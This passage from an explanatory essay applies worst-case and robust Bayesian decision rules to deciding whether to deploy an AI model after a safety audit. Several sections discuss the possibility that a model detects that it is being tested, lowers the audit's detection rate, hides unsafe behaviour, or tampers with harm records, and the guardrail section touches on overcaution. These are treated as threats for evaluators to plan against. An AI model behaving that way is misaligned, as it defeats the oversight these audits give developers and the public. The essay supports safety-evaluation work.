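An average of two numbers can't be lower than the smaller one, so adding mixtures of priors to the set never lowers a plan's minimum. Adding the limits of sequences of priors doesn't lower it either. Each plan keeps its value, so every choice stays the same.

For example, "deploy if clean" with the 80% audit is worth 0.95 at 1% and −0.5 at 30%. At 15.5%, halfway between them, it is worth 0.225, the average of the two values, so the evaluator needs to check only the end points. For the same reason, an observer can't tell from someone's choices whether they have in mind two experts or the whole range between them. This is why the theorem identifies a unique set only among closed, convex ones.

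### The least favourable prior

The worst-case evaluator chooses a plan and then supposes that the prior is the worst one for it. Now reverse the order. An imaginary opponent, whom game theorists call Nature, announces a prior from the set, and a Bayesian who accepts it responds with the best plan. Responding second can only help the evaluator, so

max over plans of min over priors ≤ min over priors of max over plans.

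By the *minimax theorem*, the two sides are equal under certain conditions. Nature's best choice on the right-hand side is the *least favourable prior*, the prior for which the best plan does worst.

With either audit, the worst-case evaluator acts like a Bayesian whose prior is 30%. With the 90% audit, a Bayesian with prior p can get 1 − 3p. This is lowest when p is 30%, where it equals the 0.1 that the worst-case rule guaranteed. With the 80% audit, a Bayesian gets 1 − 5p for priors up to 20%, and 0 above that by withholding the model. Every prior from 20% to 30% is then least favourable, and a Bayesian with a 30% prior withholds the model, as the worst-case evaluator does.

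When there are finitely many dispositions, test results and actions, this equivalence holds if the set of priors is closed and convex, the evaluator may randomise, and Nature's choice doesn't respond to the evaluator's. Infinite problems need further conditions, and Hansen and Sargent refer to a 1952 theorem by Fan that covers many such problems.

The bet on a finished tennis match shows why randomising matters. Suppose a correct pick is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Without a coin toss, the worst case is 0, but a Bayesian who knows the prior can pick the likelier winner and expect at least one half, so the two sides of the inequality differ. Tossing a coin makes them equal by guaranteeing an expected payoff of one half whoever won. Under the least favourable prior, which is 50–50, a Bayesian is indifferent between picking either player and tossing the coin, but only the toss is best in the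 worst case. The theorem guarantees that some best response to the least favourable prior is also best in the worst case, but other best responses may not be.

Hansen and Sargent work through a similar problem in which a decision-maker has data and picks one of two statistical models depending on whether the evidence passes a threshold. Moving the threshold makes one model easier to identify correctly and the other harder. The worst-case solution is the threshold at which the expected payoffs under the two models are equal. The least favourable prior is the one that would lead a Bayesian to choose the same threshold.

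This prior should not be read as the evaluator's belief. Hansen and Sargent point out that it depends on the utilities and the available options. The evaluator who withholds a model as though it had a 30% chance of being unsafe would pay only 1 cent for a ticket that returns $1 if the model is unsafe, as though the chance were 1%. The least favourable prior is still useful to inspect, an approach Hansen and Sargent trace to I. J. Good. If colleagues find 30% absurd for this model, they have a reason to revise the set.

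### Different reasons for assuming the worst

The axioms describe a consistent way to be cautious, but they don't show when this kind of caution is appropriate. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that people who assume the worst about AI often confuse several different reasons for doing so.

One reason to guard against the worst case is that an unaligned AI would be optimising against the people checking it. If ten clever people check its proposed actions for hidden flaws, it will probably find a harmful action that they miss. This is true even if only a small fraction of the possible actions are disastrous, because the AI is searching for those.

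This differs from the claim that most of the options are bad. A training process is not designed to produce misaligned models, but it may usually produce them if most of the models it can find are misaligned. If half of them were aligned, it would produce an aligned one half the time. This is an argument for a high prior probability of misalignment, which a Bayesian can accept without changing their decision rule.

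Cryptographers design for the worst case, an eavesdropper who reads every message, even though usually nobody is listening, because a method that works against that eavesdropper also works in easier situations. This is a good reason to design audits that would catch a scheming model, but a poor reason to withhold a particular model, because designing for an eavesdropper doesn't mean claiming that one is there.

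Shlegeris also describes researchers who focus on bad scenarios because their work would make the most difference there. If extra effort matters most when the chance of success is near one half, people who think disaster is unlikely should prepare for worlds worse than they expect, and people who think it is likely should prepare for better ones. This argument is about how to allocate research effort, not whether to release a model.

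Finally, many unlikely failures can add up, and people tend to underestimate how much will go wrong. If a hundred independent failures each have a 0.3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 26%. This argument too supports assigning a higher probability to failure, which an evaluator can do while still maximising expected value.

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance. An ambiguity-averse person can't assign precise probabilities, so they decide as though the probabilities were unfavourable. A risk-avoidant person gives more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are precise.

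We can tell caution about ambiguity apart from risk avoidance if we imagine a reliable registry showing that exactly 10% of such models are unsafe. After a clean result from the 80% audit, the chance that the model is unsafe is 2.2%. An evaluator who was cautious only because of ambiguity now deploys. A risk-avoidant evaluator might weight the bad outcome at 6% instead of 2.2%, and deploying would then score 1 − 21 × 0.06 = −0.26. More information about the odds will not change this evaluator's attitude to risk.

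Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better of two foundations for worst-case principles such as John Rawls's Difference Principle and the Precautionary Principle. The Difference Principle judges social arrangements by how the worst-off fare, and the Precautionary Principle favours guarding against serious harm before anyone has proved it will occur. In her view, risk avoidance correctly identifies the ethical facts that should matter to supporters of these principles. Either foundation also allows a moderate version that gives the worst case more attention without ignoring everything else. Buchak's *Weighing the risks of climate change* recommends weighting worse consequences more heavily while still counting the better ones, so that the decision remains sensitive to the cost of precaution.

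According to Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity can each justify dividing a donation among several charities. But for a safety evaluator, the two attitudes call for different remedies. Better data on comparable models would reassure someone who is averse to ambiguity. Someone who thinks the public should not bear a known 2.2% risk of disaster would need a safer model or a better audit.

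### When the model can respond to the test

Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst, and the adversarial one fits best when a model may recognise that someone is testing it. This reason supports a worst-case assumption about the detection rate, because what a model does during the audit can change how often unsafe models pass. It does not support taking the worst prior, because the developer has already trained the model and nothing it does during the audit can change whether it is unsafe.

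Suppose the evaluator accepts a prior of 10% but thinks a model that recognises the audit could lower the detection rate to 40%. "Deploy if clean" is then worth 0.9 − 20 × 0.6 × 0.1 = −0.3, so the evaluator withholds the model. If the detection rate were zero, a clean result would leave the probability of misbehaviour at 10%. A Bayesian who is confident about the prior may therefore still have good reason to be cautious about the evidence. Conversely, someone unsure of the prior may have no reason to doubt the detection rate, for example when the model is too weak to recognise a test.

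A responsive model may also violate one of the conditions for the minimax theorem. Grünwald and Dawid assume that Nature's choice doesn't depend on the decision-maker's action, and a coin toss offers protection only if the opponent can't see the result. An evaluator who picks test scenarios at random loses that protection if the model can tell which scenarios are tests.

### Fat tails and the demand for bounds

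Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment research should bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes instead of reporting average performance, because the uncertainty is partly adversarial and *fat-tailed*. In a fat-tailed distribution, rare, extreme losses contribute so much to the total that the average over ordinary cases is a poor guide. A success rate of 99.9% would be excellent in most AI research, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe.

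Navaie cites aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but does not propose that figure for AI, which lacks the base rates and well-defined failures needed to make it meaningful. Instead, Navaie proposes that the evidence required should be stronger where the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse. Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. For a pilot study, Navaie alone coded ten alignment papers. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. The sample is too small to give precise rates for the field.

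Both worst-case and Bayesian evaluators demand more evidence as the stakes rise, so severity alone does not favour one rule over the other. In the running example, if the loss from deploying an unsafe model were 1,000 instead of 20, a worst-case evaluator using the 30% prior would need an audit that misses no more than about 0.23% of unsafe models. A Bayesian with a 1% prior would tolerate a miss rate of up to 9.9%, but would deploy without any audit if the loss were 20. Fat tails support the worst-case rule more directly, because extreme events are rare in the data, which makes their probability hard to estimate and widens the set of priors.

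Navaie adds that a pass may be evidence of deception, since advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. A pass can be such evidence only if deceptive models pass more often than sound ones. In the running example sound models always pass, so a pass cannot raise the probability that a model is unsafe. If sound models passed 90% of the time and deceptive ones always did, a pass would raise a 30% prior probability of deception to about 32%. Hidden misbehaviour is more likely to make a pass uninformative than to make it strong evidence of danger.

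### The charge of excessive pessimism

The best-known attack on worst-case reasoning comes from a dispute about justice. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it, and argued that they would choose by *maximin*, picking the arrangement whose worst outcome is best. Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He thought people in Rawls's situation should maximise expected utility, treating themselves as equally likely to be anyone, which leads to a form of utilitarianism. He also objected that Rawls's theory would force society to discriminate against the legitimate needs of people who are fortunate in any way.

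Pure maximin can lead the safety evaluator to an absurd decision. It looks only at the worst outcome and ignores probabilities, which amounts to using a set of priors running from 0% to 100%. The evaluator would therefore withhold every model that could conceivably be unsafe. Even an audit that caught 99% of unsafe models would not change that decision, because if the model is certain to be unsafe, a policy of deploying after a clean result still has an expected value of −0.2.

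Defenders of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can reply that it is only as pessimistic as the set of priors. With the 80% audit, the plan "deploy if clean" has these values:

| Set of priors | Worst-case value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | −4 | Withhold |
| 1% to 30% | −0.5 | Withhold |
| 1% to 15% | 0.25 | Deploy if clean |
| 10% only | 0.5 | Deploy if clean |

The last row is ordinary expected utility. Harsanyi's objection applies to the first row and weakens as knowledge narrows the range. The reply also helps against Soares's complaint in *Knightian uncertainty* that the rule treats nature as hostile, because the axioms include no opponent and the minimum follows from a preference for hedging.

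But the reply depends heavily on the top of the range. The decision changes when the upper limit passes 20%, so an evaluator who couldn't defend a prior of 10% must now defend a limit of 30% against a colleague who says 19%. A limit may be easier to defend than a point estimate, because the evaluator only has to show that higher figures are implausible. Even so, one eccentric expert can decide the outcome by adding a high figure, and the rule ignores the 0.95 per model that the evaluator gives up if the true figure is 1%. Minimax regret, which compares each plan with the best one in hindsight, does count that loss.

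### When no prior in the set is right

The worst-case rule can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the truth lies somewhere in the set. An evaluator might allow for anything from 1% to 30% and trust a detection rate of 90%, and still be wrong in a way that neither figure covers. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend the rule to people who fear that none of their models is correct. The decision-maker has a set Q of *structured models*, which have some scientific or practical justification. They also consider every other distribution, with a penalty that increases with its distance from Q:

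V(a) = min over all p of { E_p[u(a)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }.

The penalty c(p, q) is zero only when p and q are equal. Its most convenient form is λ times the *relative entropy* of p from q, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. A smaller λ reduces the penalty on distant distributions and so represents more fear of error. An infinite λ rules them out and restores the ordinary worst-case rule, which Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore call neutral towards misspecification.

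With the entropy penalty and a single model q, the value simplifies to −λ ln E_q[exp(−u(a)/λ)]. With the 90% audit and the 30% prior, "deploy if clean" has a 70% chance of releasing a sound model, a 3% chance of releasing an unsafe one and a 27% chance of exposing an unsafe one. The ordinary worst-case value is 0.1. With λ = 100 it falls to about 0.03, and the evaluator still adopts the plan. With λ = 50 it falls to about −0.04, so the evaluator withholds the model, planning as though the chance of releasing an unsafe one were 4.5% instead of 3%.

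This evaluator violates certainty-independence. With λ = 50, it rejects the full release but would approve the same plan at half the scale, which has payoffs of +0.5 and −10 and is worth about +0.016. In utility terms, the half-sized release is a mixture of the full release and a sure payoff of 0, so certainty-independence requires the same verdict on both releases. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues show that keeping the axiom would make the decision-maker neutral towards misspecification. They replace it with a weaker version, under which a preference must stay the same when the sure payoff changes but may change when the proportions of the mixture do.

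With the extension, the evaluator has to justify another number, λ. In this case the decision changes at a λ of about 70, and Hansen and Sargent note that the axioms for such preferences do not determine how to measure the penalty.

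## Working with a set of priors

The worst-case rule goes straight from a set of priors to a decision, while *robust Bayes* updates the priors first. The evaluator states only the beliefs they can justify, applies Bayes' rule separately to every prior that fits those beliefs, and reports the range of answers or the worst of them.

In the running example, a clean result leaves the probability of hidden misbehaviour between 0.2% and 7.9% with the 80% audit, and between 0.1% and 4.1% with the 90% audit. Only the first range contains the break-even probability, so a robust Bayesian reports that a clean result is enough to decide with the 90% audit but not with the 80% audit.

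The method also works for an unknown rate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. A Bayesian who starts from Beta(2, 2) puts the expected rate of heads at 36% afterwards. If each of the two parameters may be anything from 1 to 3, the expected rate lies between 4/14 and 6/14, or 29% and 43%. (The paper prints 31% to 38%, which is too narrow for the priors it lists.)

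### Doubting a prior by a stated amount

One way to specify a set is to start from a best guess and say how far to trust it. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) gives the standard form, *ε-contamination*:

Γ = { (1 − ε)π₀ + εq : q in Q }.

Here π₀ is the best-guess prior, ε is the weight given to doubt about it, and Q contains the priors that might be right instead. The idea goes back at least to the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann in 1952. As *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes, ε = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian analysis and ε = 1 gives full ambiguity.

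Suppose the evaluator's best guess is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, and Q allows any prior. The highest prior in the set is then 0.1 + 0.9ε. After a clean result from the 80% audit, deployment makes sense only for priors below 20%, so a worst-case evaluator deploys if ε is below one ninth. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether there is more than an 11% chance that the reasoning behind the 10% is worthless, which may be easier to judge than a range of percentages. The range from 1% to 30% is also a contamination set, with a best guess of about 1.4% and an ε of 0.29.

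*Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) shows that, when Q contains every distribution over finitely many possibilities, the contamination set is the convex hull of a few extreme members. It is therefore a credal set, and a worst-case evaluator only has to check those members. The paper also covers the *total variation* set, in which the probability of any event may differ from the best guess by at most ε. With a best guess of 10% and an ε of 0.1, total variation gives a range of 0% to 20%, while contamination gives 9% to 19%. Contamination keeps nine tenths of the best guess, so for a rare danger its range extends further above the best guess than below it.

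### Deciding before or after the test

Statisticians call the worst-case rule *gamma-minimax* when they apply it to a whole plan, with Γ for the set of priors and losses in place of utilities. Let L(s, a) be the loss from action a when the truth is s, and let d be a plan that assigns an action to every test result x. The rule picks the plan d that minimises

max over π in Γ of E_π[L(s, d(x))].

*Conditional* gamma-minimax waits for the result and then picks the action a that minimises

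max over π in Γ of E_π[L(s, a) | x].

The two versions agree in the running example. Under any prior, the value of the plan "deploy if clean" is the chance of a clean result times the value of deploying after one, so the two values have the same sign. In other problems, the two versions can recommend different actions. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* argues that people should use the conditional version only if they have a single prior for some quantity and face ambiguity only about what that quantity leaves open.

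### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who certify safety-critical software began using sets of priors because of a practical problem. In the early 1990s, British regulators had to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, whose primary protection system ran on software. That system was originally required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted that. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that people were fairly confident the system met the 1 in 10,000 requirement, so they could safely treat 1 in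 1,000 as its true failure rate.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning holds. Suppose an expert says only that the failure rate is at most y, and gives probability x to being wrong. The most pessimistic prior that fits this statement puts probability 1 − x on a rate of exactly y and probability x on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then x + y − xy. To keep that chance to 1 in 1,000 when y is 1 in 10,000, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident, which is much more than "fairly confident".

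A few successful demands sharply reduce the worst-case chance of failure, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one. For an expert who is 99% confident of a rate below 1 in 2,000, that chance starts at about 1.05% and falls to 0.057% after 50 demands without a failure. No length of testing can bring it below 0.05%, because the expert has not said how far below 1 in 2,000 the rate might be.

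This method became *conservative Bayesian inference*. It has five steps:

1. Choose the claim to support, such as "the failure rate is at most b".
2. State only the prior beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as confidence θ that the rate meets a stricter engineering goal g.
3. Choose a model of the test, usually n independent trials with the same failure rate.
4. Among all the priors that fit the stated beliefs, find the one that leaves the claim with the lowest probability after the test.
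5. Accept the claim only if that probability is high enough.

### The worst prior for a test without failures

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) solves the fourth step for claims about a bound. When the test has no failures, the paper's answer follows from a short argument.

A system with failure rate x passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises. After a test with no failures, confidence that the failure rate is at most b is A/(A + B), where A is the sum of prior probability times (1 − x)ⁿ over rates up to b, and B is the same sum over rates above b. The worst prior makes A as small as possible and B as large as possible.

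The evaluator has placed probability θ on rates at or below g. This adds least to A if all of it sits exactly at g, where a system that meets the goal is least likely to pass. The remaining 1 − θ could lie anywhere above g. Below b it would add to A, so the worst prior puts it above b. There it adds most to B if it sits just above the bound, where a system that breaks the bound is most likely to pass. The lowest possible confidence in the bound is therefore

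θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose the goal is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 1 in 1,000, and the model completes 3,000 trials without a failure. A system at the goal has a 74.1% chance of doing this, and one at the bound has a 4.97% chance. The clean test therefore multiplies the odds that the model meets the bound by about 14.9. In terms of the running example, the model is unsafe if its failure rate exceeds the bound, and the evaluator deploys it when the probability of "unsafe" is below 4.8%.

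| Prior confidence in the goal | Worst-case confidence in the bound | Worst-case probability of "unsafe" | Decision | Clean trials needed to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.3% | 0.7% | Deploy | 887 |
| 50% | 93.7% | 6.3% | Withhold | 3,327 |
| 10% | 62.3% | 37.7% | Withhold | 5,767 |

An evaluator who began with a uniform prior over all failure rates would report 95% confidence in the bound. The conservative figure is higher than 95% in the first row and lower in the other two, so conservative inference does not always require more testing. Prior evidence raises the conservative figure if the evaluator can defend it.

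Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. According to a RAND Corporation study, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. Under conservative inference, the requirement falls to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than people, and rises to 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

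They also considered an updated version of the car, since AI developers often face the same situation. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles and the evaluator is 99% confident that the new one is no worse. The new version must still drive about 19 million clean miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did. The evaluator had strong direct evidence that the old version met the goal, but the case for the new one rests on a comparison that has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

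### Cautious for one claim, rash for another

The worst prior depends on the claim being assessed. Zhao and colleagues show that no single prior is worst for every measure of reliability, and that a prior chosen to be pessimistic about one measure can be optimistic about another.

The middle row of the table shows how large the error can be. If the evaluator wants the worst-case *expected* failure rate instead of confidence in the bound, the worst prior still puts half its probability at 1 in 10,000, but the other half is now at about 1 in 1,900. A higher rate would be worse if true, but the 3,000 clean trials would make it less probable. The expected failure rate under this prior is about 1.9 in 10,000. If a colleague then reuses the prior, as a cautious choice, to check the bound of 1 in 1,000, they will report 100% confidence because all of its probability lies below the bound. The correct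 worst case is 94%. The reverse mistake is milder here. The prior that is worst for the bound gives an expected rate of about 1.6 in 10,000, which is below the correct worst case of 1.9.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for another common claim, that the software will handle its next m demands without failing. The evaluator may divide the possible failure rates into any number of intervals and state a probability for each. The worst prior places each interval's probability at a single point. After a test without failures, that point depends on a critical failure rate, which is high enough to threaten future demands but low enough for the software to have passed the test. The point is the upper end of each interval below the critical rate, the lower end of each interval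 above it, and the critical rate itself in the interval that contains it. The critical rate and the worst-case answer depend on each other, so the evaluator solves for both together. As the intervals become finer, the answer approaches what an ordinary, fully specified prior would give.

Salako and Muhammad's comparison with a uniform prior shows how much a full prior can assume without anyone noticing. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands give about 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three intervals, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The worst prior that fits those probabilities requires 46,861 clean demands. Dropping the assumption about the prior's shape inside the intervals therefore adds about 42,000 demands.

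If the evaluator has divided the possible failure rates into only two intervals, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, however many successes there have been. This happens because the lower interval includes a rate of zero, which a failure rules out, and the upper one includes rates at which a system almost always fails. The evaluator can avoid this only with evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

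Salako and Muhammad also distinguish conservatism from robustness. An analysis is robust if the best and worst answers are close together, so that the choice of prior hardly matters. A conservative evaluator checks only whether the worst answer is acceptable. After a clean result from the 90% audit, the highest probability of "unsafe" is about 40 times the lowest, so the analysis is not robust. A conservative evaluator still deploys, because even the highest probability is below break-even.

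### A bound on harm from plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, combine a single prior with a worst-case search. They consider a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if harm is too likely. The probability of harm depends on which theory of the world is true, and nobody knows which one is. Averaging the theories' forecasts is dangerous if the true theory is outweighed by the others. Acting on the most alarming forecast is safe, but it lets a very implausible theory block everything. They therefore look for a theory that is both alarming and well supported.

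In the simpler case the data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every observation is a separate draw from the same distribution. Let P(τ | D) be the posterior probability of theory τ given data D, and h(τ) the probability of harm from the proposed action if τ is true. The guardrail finds the theory τ′ with the highest product P(τ | D) × h(τ). According to the theorem, once there is enough data,

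h(τ*) ≤ h(τ′),

where τ* is the true theory. An action that looks safe enough under τ′ is then at least as safe in reality. The theorem assumes that the theories form a list, possibly infinite, that no two of them predict the same distribution of data, and that the true one is on the list with a prior above zero.

The proof relies on the true theory, τ*, becoming the most probable one given enough i.i.d. data. τ′ is then no more probable than τ*. Since the product of probability and predicted harm is at least as large for τ′ as for τ*, τ′ must predict at least as much harm.

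For example, suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and imply risks of harm of 0.1%, 2% and 30%. The average risk, weighted by probability, is 3.7%. The guardrail instead uses 30%, because the third theory has the largest product of probability and risk. The theorem's weakness is that it proves some amount of data is sufficient without giving the amount, so nobody can tell whether a particular guardrail has enough.

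An AI agent's observations are rarely i.i.d., because its actions affect what it sees next, so the true theory may never become the most probable. Bengio and colleagues use the weaker fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the kept set always contains the true theory, and the highest risk of harm in the set is always an upper bound on the true risk. With the three theories above, an α of 0.2 would drop the third theory and give a bound of 2%, while an α of 0.05 would keep it and give a bound of 30%.

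One experiment tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent earns more by finding good arms, but the machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. Guardrails with α near 1 rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging over the theories. The agent started by assigning equal probability to 1,024 possible reward patterns, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, which is well within the range where the guardrail rejects almost every action.

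Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems, since some theories will predict harm from harmless actions however much data there is. But a small α can help prevent tampering with records of harm. The theory that a signal means "harm occurred" and the theory that it means "someone recorded harm" make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the record. A guardrail with a small α keeps both theories in its set, which provides grounds for blocking the first act of tampering. The guarantee still depends on a prior, because the evaluator needs a lower limit on the prior probability of a true theory that nobody has identified in order to choose α.

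### Who sets the boundaries

The verdict can depend on exactly where the evaluator draws the limit, as with the range from 1% to 30%. After the 3,000 clean trials in the table, the decision changes when prior confidence in the goal passes about 57%, and two experts could easily disagree about whether it is 50% or 60%. Bishop and colleagues concede that experts find it hard to state even one or two points of their prior and are very poor at judging extreme probabilities.

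Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on what share of similar systems that passed the same checks later proved free of safety faults. They expect strong confidence to come mainly from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops a car. A large language model is not simple in this sense, so its evaluator would have to look for 90% confidence in something built around the model, such as a filter or a shutdown mechanism.

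Even thorough checks can mislead. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly safety assessments made before operation can go wrong. Conservative inference doesn't protect against such errors, because a 99% derived from a wrong 90% is also wrong.

Another option is to use data to decide which distributions belong in the set. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) build a set for each new case a model has to classify. The set contains every distribution under which similar training examples are at least a chosen fraction as likely as they are under the best-fitting distribution. It is wide where similar examples are scarce and narrow where they are plentiful. A fraction of 1 leaves only the best estimate, and as the fraction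 approaches 0 the rule becomes Wald's minimax over all outcomes. Somebody still has to choose the fraction, but because the same one applies to every case, it is harder to adjust in favour of a particular verdict. The method helps less with catastrophic behaviour that has never occurred, because the set would be too wide to support any decision except withholding.

### Whether trials are independent

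The calculations for failure rates treat a test as a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who apply sets of priors to language models, defend this assumption for tasks that each start in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. Their method groups tasks into domains such as law and coding, weights each domain by how often users request it, and reports upper and lower limits on reliability. They exclude agents that carry memory or the effects of tool use from one task to the next, because an early mistake can then cause later ones. These agents include many of the systems that safety evaluators worry about most.

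Robust Bayes can include doubts about the likelihood, because a set may contain different likelihoods as well as different priors, as *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) notes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds another unknown, the chance that a test fails when the previous one failed. If that chance is higher than the overall failure rate, failures cluster, and so do successes.

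A small doubt can have a large effect. Take the evaluator with 90% prior confidence in the goal and suppose they allow a 1% chance that the trials are positively correlated. In the worst case, this 1% belongs to a system that fails either every trial or none, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing them all. Such a system passes a test of any length with probability 99.9%. Their theorem then gives these figures for confidence in the bound:

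| Clean trials | Trials certainly independent | 1% chance of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 81.8% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 0.4% |

More successes eventually reduce confidence. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has almost no chance of passing 100,000 independent trials, so the correlated system becomes the better explanation. Most people would conclude that the failure rate is far below 1 in 10,000, but this evaluator never stated any confidence in such low rates. The result is extreme because the evaluator stated so few beliefs, but it is reasonable to be suspicious of a long run of successes. Salako and Zhao point out that such a run could also mean that the test cases were too easy or that the scoring missed failures. With an AI model, it could mean that the model recognised the test.

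Confidence levels off at about 98.9% instead of collapsing if the 90% refers to a system with no faults at all, since such a system passes every test. Salako and Zhao found that a few failures can also help, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out a system whose trials all turn out alike. Otherwise, they advise evaluators to gather evidence against correlation before testing, because the test results alone may never provide it.

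## Limiting regret and weighing best against worst

In the running example, an evaluator who follows the worst-case rule withholds the model and ignores the 0.95 that "deploy if clean" would yield at a prior of 1%. An evaluator who wants to weigh that gain against the possible loss of 0.5 can use *minimax regret*, which limits how far a decision could fall short of the best one, or the economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which averages the best and worst cases.

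### Minimax regret

The *regret* of an action is the gap between its payoff and that of the best available action, once the truth is known. If u(a, s) is the utility of action a when the truth is s, then

R(a, s) = [max over a′ of u(a′, s)] − u(a, s),

and the rule picks the action whose largest regret over all s is smallest. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, credit it to Niehans and to Savage, whose axioms also support the single prior.

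In the running example, if 1% of such models are unsafe, the best plan is "deploy if clean", worth 0.95. If 30% are unsafe, the best plan is to withhold the model, worth 0.

| Plan | Regret if 1% are unsafe | Regret if 30% are unsafe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Deploy if clean | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deploy without an audit | 0.16 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The largest regret always falls at one end of the range, so the evaluator can ignore the shares in between. After a clean result, an evaluator using minimax regret deploys, whereas one using the worst-case rule withholds.

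When the safe option is worth 0, the rule compares the most the plan could gain with the most it could lose. A Bayesian whose prior is the midpoint of the range, 15.5%, would reach the same decision. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) finds the same equivalence for a planner who knows how well people fare under the current policy but knows only how they voted on the proposed one. Under maximin, the planner keeps the current policy whatever the vote. Under minimax regret, the planner switches if the share of people who prefer the proposed policy exceeds average welfare under the current one, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If average welfare is 0.6, for example, a 70% vote is enough.

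The verdict now depends on both ends of the evaluator's range. With the lower end at 1%, the verdict changes to "withhold" only when the upper end passes 39%, compared with 20% under the worst-case rule. But if a colleague persuades the evaluator to drop every figure below 10%, that also brings the verdict to the point of changing, which could not happen under the worst-case rule.

### What counts as hindsight

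The figures of 0.5 and 0.95 compare the evaluator with someone who knows the share of unsafe models but still has to rely on the audit. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) measures regret in this way, as the most a person could expect to gain, under any prior in the set, by switching from one action to another.

Halpern and Leung instead compare the evaluator with someone who knows whether this particular model is unsafe, as does *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026). By that definition, "deploy if clean" has no regret if the model is sound and an average regret of 4 if it is unsafe, because one unsafe model in five passes and causes a loss of 20. Withholding has a regret of 1 if the model is sound. Across the range of priors, the largest expected regret is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for "deploy if clean" and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for withholding,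 so the evaluator withholds.

The two definitions agree when there is only one prior, because the benchmark is then the same for every plan. With a range of priors they can give opposite verdicts, so an evaluator who reports a regret has to say which definition they used. For a regulator setting a policy for many models, the better benchmark seems to be one that assumes the share of unsafe models is known, since even a regulator who knew that share would have to work with imperfect audits.

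### Tossing a coin

The evaluator can reduce the largest regret further by randomising. Suppose they follow "deploy if clean" with probability q and otherwise withhold the model. Their regret is 0.95(1 − q) if 1% are unsafe and 0.5q if 30% are. The larger regret is minimised when the two are equal, at q = 0.95/1.45, or about 0.66, where both are about 0.33.

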